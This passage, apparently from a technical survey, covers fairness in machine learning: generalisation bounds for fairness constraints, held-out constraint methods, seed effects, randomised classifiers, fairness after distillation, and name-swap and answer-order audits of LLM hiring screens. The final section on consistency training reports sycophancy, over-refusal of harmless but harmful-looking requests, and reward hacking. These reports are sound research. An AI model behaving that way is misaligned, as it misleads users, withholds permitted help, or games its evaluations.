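Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, give a more general account. They define the fairness generalisation error as the expected gap on new data minus the gap on the training data. For demographic parity, if we treat the group sizes n₀ and n₁ as fixed, one of their bounds becomes

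error ≤ (1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2)) × √(nI/2)

where n is the total number of examples. I is the mutual information between the trained model and the training inputs, including the sensitive attribute. It measures how much the model reveals about the particular people it trained on, and it is high for a model that memorises them.

With 1,000 people in two equal groups, the bound is 0.089√I. If one group has 100 people, it is 0.244√I, or 2.7 times as large for the same amount of memorisation. The labels do not appear in the bound, so a network can overfit demographic parity without using them. A similar bound for equalised odds depends on the size of the smallest combination of group and label.

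This suggested a simple remedy of drawing half of every training batch from each group. Laakom and colleagues tested it on COMPAS, a dataset about whether defendants reoffend, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The table shows the parity gap on test data for three fairness penalties.

| Penalty | 250 examples, ordinary batches | 250 examples, balanced | 2,500 examples, ordinary batches | 2,500 examples, balanced |
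|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDP | 0.056 | 0.042 | 0.026 | 0.003 |
| HSIC | 0.101 | 0.059 | 0.098 | 0.008 |
| Prejudice Remover | 0.128 | 0.106 | 0.136 | 0.126 |

Balancing always helped, but the improvement was about tenfold for only two of the penalties, and only with plenty of data. These figures do not show that balancing works by reducing overfitting, because balanced batches might make the penalty more effective on the training data too.

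### Fair for one attribute, worse for another

In the X-ray experiment, the equal-loss penalty reduced the AUC gap between men and women for one condition, lung consolidation, from 0.088 to 0.016, but the differences between age groups grew, a pattern computer scientists call fairness gerrymandering.

Cherepanova and colleagues found something similar in face recognition. They used a dataset labelled by race to test the network that had stricter training for women. It was less accurate than the ordinary network for all four groups. Accuracy fell most for the Asian group, which already had the lowest (from 90.2% to 85.6%), and least for the Indian group, which had the highest (from 94.7% to 92.1%).

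A model that is invariant when sex is flipped and when age is flipped is also invariant when both are flipped, because symmetry transformations can be combined. Equal selection rates for each sex and each age group, however, do not guarantee equal rates for combinations of sex and age. An employer who hires all the young women and old men, and nobody else, can have equal hiring rates for both sexes and both age groups while rejecting every old woman and every young man.

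### Enforcing constraints on held-out data

Cherepanova and colleagues tried to keep a network from overfitting its fairness constraints by computing the penalty on a separate validation set, but the test gaps got no better. They suspect that the network overfitted the penalty on the validation set as well.

In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) had used held-out data more sparingly. In their method, the network's weights depend directly only on the training set. The validation set determines a few multipliers, about one per constraint, that control how heavily training penalises each violation. A multiplier rises when the validation set shows that its constraint is violated. There are too few multipliers to encode the details of thousands of people. In the versions for which Cotter and colleagues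 prove guarantees, the expected difference between validation and test violations does not depend on the size of the network.

They tested a simplified version on four datasets, with half of the training data reserved for validation. The table compares this split with using all the data for both training and validation. A violation above zero is the amount by which the classifier breaks its worst constraint on test data.

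| Dataset | Violation, shared data | Violation, held-out data | Error, shared data | Error, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates | 0.022 | −0.008 | 17.3% | 19.9% |
| Business listings | 0.073 | 0.072 | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| Adult (income) | 0.011 | 0.005 | 15.6% | 16.9% |
| COMPAS | 0.038 | 0.004 | 35.3% | 37.8% |

On three of the four datasets, violations fell and errors rose. Some of the extra error probably comes from fitting the weights to only half the data. The networks had just 50 hidden neurons. The method might do little for a network that fits its training data perfectly, since a larger multiplier has no effect on a penalty that is already zero.

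Being large does not by itself prevent a network from satisfying fairness constraints. Chen and colleagues prove that sufficiently wide networks with one hidden layer can come close to the best accuracy that such constraints allow, provided the networks' weights stay within a fixed distance of their starting values. The proof does not address how to sample properly from each group.

### Different seeds, different gaps

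Even without a fairness constraint, two networks with nearly the same accuracy can differ in how they treat groups. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained 50 networks to predict from US census data whether a person has a high income. They measured the gaps between men and women in true and false positive rates, and averaged the two. This average varied much more between runs than overall performance did.

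The order of the training examples caused most of the variation. Between runs with the same order but different starting weights, the gaps had a correlation of 0.94 across epochs, compared with 0.04 between runs with the same starting weights but different orders. The most recent batches affect the gap most, so it can change a lot from one epoch to the next. Women with high incomes were the smallest group in the data, and the predictions for them changed most often.

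This resembles spontaneous symmetry breaking, but the data here are not symmetric between men and women, so the trained networks are not transformed copies of one another and their gaps need not average to zero. An ensemble would reduce the effect of the random seed but keep any gap the runs share.

Some of the spread between runs is also measurement noise. Suppose the test set includes 500 women with high incomes, and a second run changes the prediction for 50 of them, where each change is equally likely to fix an error or introduce one. The measured true positive rate then shifts with a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points, even if the two networks are equally accurate for such women in the whole population. Using the same test set for every run, as Ganesh and colleagues did, does not remove this noise.

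But noise cannot explain everything, because the researchers could widen or narrow the gap by reordering the training data. They trained finished networks for one more epoch, with equal numbers of high-income and low-income women in the last batches, and the gap fell about as much as with standard fairness methods. When the last batches had three low-income women for each high-income one, the gap grew, even in networks trained with a fairness penalty. Overall performance changed little in either case, so one more epoch can undo a fairness constraint without any obvious sign.

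Developers could also train many networks and keep the one with the smallest gap. They would then need to measure that network's gap on fresh data, because its gap on the data used to choose it is likely to be small partly by chance.

### Deciding by lot

Sometimes no single network found in training satisfies a constraint, but a random choice between several does. Suppose one classifier accepts 60% of group A and 50% of group B, with an error of 15%. Another accepts 50% of A and 60% of B, with an error of 17%. Choosing between them by a fair coin flip for each case accepts 55% of each group, with an error of 16%.

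This works because a random mixture's rates and error are weighted averages of its members' rates and errors. Mixing the best policies failed in the lever game because two players had to draw the same lever independently, but here each decision needs only one draw. Averaging the two networks' *weights* would generally not work, since it can produce a quite different classifier.

Cotter and colleagues save 100 versions of a network during training and then look for the best mixture. If version *t* has probability pₜ, error eₜ and violation vₜ of a given constraint, the problem is

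minimise Σ pₜeₜ, subject to Σ pₜvₜ ≤ ε for each constraint

where ε is the violation they are willing to accept. This is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. With *m* constraints, some best solution uses at most *m* + 1 versions, so a single constraint never requires more than two.

An applicant might reasonably object to such a lottery, because two people with identical files can get different decisions solely because of the draw. A rejected applicant could also apply again in the hope of a better draw. Drawing one classifier for everybody would avoid this, but that classifier would favour one group.

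One defence of the lottery is that the draw matters only where the classifiers disagree, and many people accept a coin toss between equally good candidates. If the employer in the earlier example had one place left for Alan and Beth, who both scored 6, a coin toss would treat them alike. But a mixture can also randomise cases that are not close. If one of its classifiers is worse for a certain group, members of that group risk being assigned to it.

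### After further training

Developers often adapt a finished model to a new task or compress it to save computation. The model stays flip invariant after these changes if it never receives the sensitive attribute, much as an equivariant architecture keeps its symmetry whatever its weights. A language model gets names as part of its text, so developers cannot remove the attribute by deleting a column. Equal rates across groups depend on the weights and the population, so further training can change them.

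Suppose a network's last layer receives two features, "score plus bias" and "score minus bias". Weights of ½ and ½ cancel the bias. If a later developer retrains only the last layer and ends up with weights of 1 and 0, the bias returns in full. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) studied this situation with over 10,000 networks trained on Waterbirds, with the background as the sensitive attribute. Retraining the last layer could undo the original fairness constraint, but the constraint still changed which combinations of accuracy and fairness the later developer could reach, especially when that developer wanted a different kind of fairness.

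A constraint on the features themselves lasts longer. If the features have the same distribution in both groups, so does the output of any last layer that uses only those features. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Fair Learning*, applied this idea separately among people with the same correct label, which gives equalised odds. They penalised the statistical dependence between the features and the sensitive attribute, then froze the features and trained a new last layer without the penalty. In experiments on tabular, text and image data, the new layer largely preserved the gains in fairness. This result does not cover cases where a developer also retrains the features.

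Retraining on balanced data does not reliably improve fairness either. *SWiFT* (2025) found that it helped on some datasets but made the model less fair than the original on others. Adding a fairness term to the loss worked better.

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to copy a larger one, the teacher. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) examined distillation for speech recognition in 27 combinations of model, numerical precision and dataset. The gaps between demographic groups narrowed in 21 combinations, widened in four and barely changed in two. But every group's error rate rose, and the gaps narrowed only in relative terms. For example, if error rates of 10% and 20% rise to 13% and 24%, the ratio falls from 2 to 1.85 while the difference grows from 10 to 11 percentage points. Two other forms of compression, pruning (removing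 weights) and quantisation to fewer than 8 bits (storing weights less precisely), did more harm to the groups that were already worse served.

Results for other kinds of model are also mixed. In *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026), distillation on the Adult income data reduced the equalised-odds gap between the sexes from 0.093 to 0.080 but increased the gap between racial groups from 0.431 to 0.490. The increase could be due to chance, because the minimum group size was 20 people out of 2,000 and some racial groups may have been very small. For language models, *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) describes the effects of pruning on fairness as contradictory and notes that a biased teacher model passes its biases on to the student.

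A related technique, dataset distillation, compresses the training data into a few artificial examples. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) found that standard fairness methods were generally unreliable when applied before or after the compression. Giving the groups suitable weights during compression worked better, because ordinary compression represents each group in proportion to its size and so favours the majority.

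## Language models that should ignore names and answer order

Employers use language models to screen job applications, usually intending the results to have two symmetries. The model's judgement of an applicant should not change when only the name changes, nor should its choice between two applicants change when their résumés swap places in the prompt, the text the model receives.

The first symmetry group consists of all the ways to swap names on a list, and the model's judgement should be invariant under them. The second consists of the K! permutations of K answer options. The model's answer should also be invariant under these if it gives the content of the chosen option. If it gives a letter, such as "B", the answer should instead be equivariant, meaning that the letter changes to match the option's new position.

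Names occur alongside particular places, periods and occupations in the training text, so swapping two names everywhere would change the distribution of the text. If these associations or a preference introduced by later tuning affect a hiring judgement, the symmetry breaking is explicit.

### Name-swap audits

In a name-swap audit, researchers give a model the same application under different names and compare the decisions. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models, each on 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles for real job postings. Each pair had one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name, and the model decided separately whether each applicant should get a phone interview.

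GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, accepted White names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black names. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve newer models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

These averages understate how often the models treated the two applicants differently. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest racial gap, 3.01 points, but it treated the applicants differently in 15.2% of the pairs. About 2,180 of these pairs favoured the Black name and 1,460 the White name, so most of the differences cancelled out. GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap, but it treated the applicants differently in at least 2.3% of the pairs, the lowest share for any newer model. As with the separate cut-offs in the last section, equal rates do not imply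 invariance. Some of the differences may be noise, because a model can give different answers to identical requests.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether adding realistic context to a prompt affects bias. The study used 111 real résumés, and every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, four open models had racial gaps below about 2 percentage points. Adding a company's name, location and description of its culture raised the gap for Mistral Small 24B from 2 to 11 points and produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gaps favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men, even after the researchers deleted every phrase about diversity from the company's description.

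The models' written reasoning did not reveal the effect. For 63 résumés, changing the applicant's apparent race or gender changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) asked 22 models to choose between two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, then swapped the names and asked again. The test covered 70 professions and produced about 30,700 valid choices. Every model chose women more often, on average 56.9% of the time. This preference was stronger in professions with more women (a correlation of 0.48), which suggests that associations in the training text contribute to it. When the models instead scored each CV separately from 1 to 10, the difference between men and women was negligible.

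### Findings in opposite directions

Other audits found an advantage for men. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) added male and female identities from six racial or ethnic groups to 2,484 anonymous résumés. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. As the recruiter, GPT-4o-mini gave men $899 more on average, although it chose women more often in Rozado's test.

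The men's and women's résumés in the salary test differed in wording as well as name, with words such as "decisive" in the men's versions and "empathetic" in the women's. Keita and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 300 résumés with identical descriptions in both versions. The man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models acting as the recruiter, but in only one of four acting as the expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the original gap.

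Results also conflict when the tasks are more alike. In *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025), models chose between equally qualified men and women, and the share of women chosen ranged from 1.4% for Ministral to 87.3% for Gemma. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured women in Rozado's test, but in *FAIRE* (2025) it gave men an average rank of 1.11 and women 1.89, where 1 is best.

The order of the résumés can reverse the apparent direction of a gender preference. Rozado's models chose the first résumé 63.5% of the time and the woman's 56.9% of the time. Since each sex came first equally often, these averages imply that the models chose the woman about 70.4% of the time when her résumé came first and 43.4% when it came second. An audit that always listed the man first would have shown an apparent preference for men in the same models.

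### What a name swap can and cannot show

If only the name in a prompt changes, a consistent difference in the output shows that the name had an effect, but not which property of the name was responsible. Keita and colleagues note that names also signal education, income and citizenship, and that even the number of pieces a model splits a name into can change results.

Some effects may come from individual names rather than the groups they suggest. In *Fragile preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2026) used only common names of White Americans, yet Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 trials. With 30 names to compare, one such result could arise by chance, but this model's choices were uneven across the whole list. An audit therefore needs many names per group to separate a group effect from a preference for a few names.

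Finding no gap does not prove that a model ignores race either. The model may not have inferred the intended group from the name, or the bias may depend on other details. Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured applicants linked to two historically Black colleges, Howard University and Morehouse College, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. The colleges may also signal other things, such as prestige.

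A model can also pass on bias without making a decision itself. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly one million résumé summaries written by four models. Changing the candidate's name left the facts in the summaries largely stable but subtly changed the evaluative language, mostly at the extremes of the distribution. When another model made hiring decisions from the summaries, changing the name could move its decisions in either direction, which an audit of average gaps could miss.

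### How much order matters

Multiple-choice questions allow a cleaner test of order because their correct answers are known. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, used MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions on 57 subjects. They put the correct answer first in every question, then second, third and fourth. The table shows the percentage-point difference in accuracy between the best and worst positions.

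| Model | English, direct answer | English, step by step | Chinese, step by step | Arabic, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 |

Larger models generally did better in English but were not always robust in other languages. The Chinese and Arabic tests each sampled 1,425 questions, too many for chance to explain gaps of 20 points or more. These figures could also underestimate the asymmetry, because answers that change in opposite directions cancel out, as in the name-swap audits.

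Order has more influence when there is no clearly correct answer. Yin and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of similar résumés, one from a man and one from a woman. The model chose the résumé in its favoured position 92.8% of the time, but chose the woman's only 54.8% of the time. The 92.8% figure overstates the effect of order for ordinary pairs, because the researchers had selected résumés for which order changed the choice.

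The favoured position also depended on quality, with models tending to choose the first of two strong options but the second of two weak ones. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first résumé only at the highest of four quality levels. If the artificial CVs in Rozado's study were mostly strong, this might help explain why nearly all the models there favoured the first CV.

### Data, architecture or later tuning

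Order is not an exact symmetry of ordinary text either. News articles, for example, put the most important information first. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) tested the influence of data directly by training eight models to find documents that answer a question. They placed the relevant passage at the beginning, middle or end of the training documents. All eight models came to favour the position where the passage had appeared in training.

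Training on all three positions equally reduced sensitivity to position by 56% to 87%. For ModernBERT-base, the gap between the best and worst positions was 43% of the best score after training on early passages and 9% after balanced training. The experiment used small search models, so it does not show how much training data contribute to order effects in large chat models.

A chat model's architecture also treats positions differently. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its attention lets each token draw information only from itself and earlier tokens. Tokens in the second résumé can therefore draw on the first résumé, but not the reverse.

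Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that repeated one-directional attention favours the earliest tokens. Suppose there are three tokens, and each one pays equal attention to itself and all earlier ones. After one layer, the third token's content comes equally from all three. In the second layer, it also takes in the second token's new content, half of which came from the first. The shares of the three original tokens in the third token's content become:

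| Layers | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |

As the number of layers grows without limit, the first token's share of influence approaches 100%. Two features of real models weaken this effect. Common position encodings, which tell the model how far apart tokens are, favour nearby tokens. Residual connections carry each token's content forward unchanged alongside the result of attention. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) include both features in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* and find that influence is often U-shaped, highest at the beginning and end of the text. Their predictions closely matched measured influence in 30 combinations of model and dataset.

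Tuning can also add biases. Developers often tune chat models with reward models, which score possible answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found order effects in every reward model tested. Most favoured the first answer over the last, but one strongly favoured the last. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) compared models before and after tuning on seven kinds of misleading cue, such as a suggested answer. In four of five model families, the untuned model changed its answer 0.2% to 4% as often as the tuned one. This is only indirect evidence about order, since a suggested answer adds content to the prompt rather than reordering it.

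All three causes are therefore plausible, but none of these studies separates their effects in a large chat model. One-directional attention alone cannot explain why the favoured position changes with the quality of the options. Whichever cause is responsible, the symmetry breaking is explicit, because each one treats positions differently.

### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to ignore race and gender. Karvonen and Marks found that this can succeed in a simple test and fail in a realistic one. Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed the measurable racial gap in the commercial models when the prompt included the company's description, but the gap returned when the prompt also limited acceptance to the top 10% of candidates.

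Qwen3-32B's results in English and Arabic showed that step-by-step reasoning had similar limits in reducing order effects. Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 was almost unaffected by order when it reasoned at length before answering, though they tested this on questions with one correct answer. In Rozado's hiring test, reasoning models did not consistently show less gender bias.

### Averaging over both orders

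A program can also run the model on both orders and combine the answers, which is orbit averaging over a group with two elements. Yin and colleagues give a simple account of how this can fail. Suppose a language model gives each applicant a hidden score, adds 0.2 to the score of whichever applicant comes first, and chooses the higher total. Kim's score is 5.0, and the table shows the model's choice for three possible values of Lee's score.

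| Lee's score | Kim listed first | Lee listed first |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | Lee (5.3 against 5.2) | Lee (5.5 against 5.0) |
| 5.1 | Kim (5.2 against 5.1) | Lee (5.3 against 5.0) |
| 5.0 | Kim (5.2 against 5.0) | Lee (5.2 against 5.0) |

In the first row, the two answers agree and Lee wins. In the other rows, they contradict each other, and a vote ends in a 1–1 tie. The vote restores the symmetry because it treats both orders alike, but it doesn't distinguish the second row, where Lee has the higher score, from the third, where the scores are equal. Choosing one order at random doesn't help either, since it only randomizes who gets the advantage of being first.

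The remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choices more random, and ask the model many times with the applicants in each order. Suppose the higher temperature adds a random number between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first applicant's total. If Lee's score is 5.1, the model chooses Lee 37.5% of the time when Kim is first and 87.5% of the time when Lee is first, an average of 62.5%. If both scores are 5.0, the average is 50%.

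With 100 runs in each order, Lee would win about 125 of the 200 choices in the second row, with a standard deviation of about 6, so the preference would be clear. Five runs in each order would usually be too few. If the software reports the model's probabilities, averaging them over one run in each order gives the same information.

Yin and colleagues repeatedly sampled answers for 12 pairs of colours that had produced contradictory answers. In eight pairs, one colour won significantly more often overall, so these contradictions were not simply ties. But the average identifies the option with the higher hidden score only if being first helps both options equally. Otherwise, the average is still symmetric but may favour the wrong option.

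Averaging a model's output over both orders makes the result independent of order for any pair of options, even unfamiliar ones, because the symmetry comes from the calculation rather than from training. The number of runs grows quickly with the number of options, and four options need 24, one for each order. Rotating the four options through the four positions takes only four runs, but it guarantees invariance only under those rotations.

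A program can similarly judge each application under every name on a fixed list and average the results, so that the applicant's real name has no influence. Removing the name achieves this in one run. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", the models slightly favoured Candidate A (52.3%). When the labels alternated between men and women, the models selected both equally often. Averaging over names or removing them still leaves other clues, such as the colleges in the test by Karvonen and Marks.

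### Editing internal representations

Karvonen and Marks also changed the numbers inside the model that carry information about race and gender. At each layer, a model represents a token as a long list of numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with many dimensions. They calculated the average point for texts about White people and for texts about Black people. The difference between these averages, after rescaling, is a direction *u* associated with race. They found a direction for gender in the same way.

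They then moved every point *v* to a neutral position along each direction:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the position of *v* along *u*, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. If the group averages lie at 1 and 3, *b* is 2, and every point moves to 2 along this direction while keeping its other coordinates. The edit applies to every token at every layer and requires no further training.

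The edit kept the gaps below 2.5 percentage points in every setting tested, and typically below 1 point. The directions came from short artificial texts, but the edit also worked on real résumés, with other company descriptions, and when the applicant's college was the only hint of race. This is stronger evidence of transfer than there was for the instructions. The test measured average gaps, so it does not guarantee invariance for each applicant, and it covered only two racial groups and two genders.

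The method lowered accuracy on MMLU by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and by 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. It also requires access to a model's internals, which outside users of commercial models usually lack. *One Bias After Another* applied a similar edit to the order effect in reward models. The edit reduced the effect in many cases but did not eliminate it.

### Consistency training

Consistency training changes a model's weights so that irrelevant cues have less effect. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested it at Google DeepMind in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. One of their targets was sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's opinion even when it is wrong. They first paired each clean question with a copy that included a cue, such as a user's preference for a wrong answer.

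The first method, BCT, records the model's answer to the clean question, then trains the model to give the same answer when the cue is present. The second method, ACT, penalises differences between the model's activations on the two prompts, at the final tokens the prompts share. The table shows how often the models avoided the wrong answer the user suggested.

| Model | Before | After BCT | After ACT |
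|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

The test questions came from MMLU, which was not in the training data, so the improvement carried over to new questions. But the cue was still a suggested answer, and the study did not test names or the order of options. A model can also learn to ignore too much. When Irpan and colleagues used BCT to make Gemini 2.5 Flash resist disguised harmful requests, its compliance in one test fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. However, the share of harmless but harmful-looking requests it answered also fell, from 98.1% to 73.1%.

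For names, the clean prompt could be an application without a name. Applying the method to answer order raises a further problem, because neither order is the clean one. If the model's answers under the two orders contradict each other, training needs another target, such as the average over both orders.

A simpler option is to randomise the order during training, which is a form of data augmentation. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) did this for Rubric-ARM, a model that judges which of two responses is better. Its accuracy stayed stable when the responses swapped places, while the accuracy of another judge, RRM-7B, fell from 75.8% to 29.6% on one test. The two models differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of randomising.

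A model can answer consistently and still be wrong. Irpan and colleagues trained only on harmful requests that the model refused in their plain form, because otherwise it could have learned to comply consistently. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that the same consistency methods reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) but increased sycophancy. Disagreement between two models of different sizes was about ten times as high on the reward-hacking prompts as on the sycophancy ones. Sycophancy was already the more consistent behaviour, so training for consistency reinforced it.
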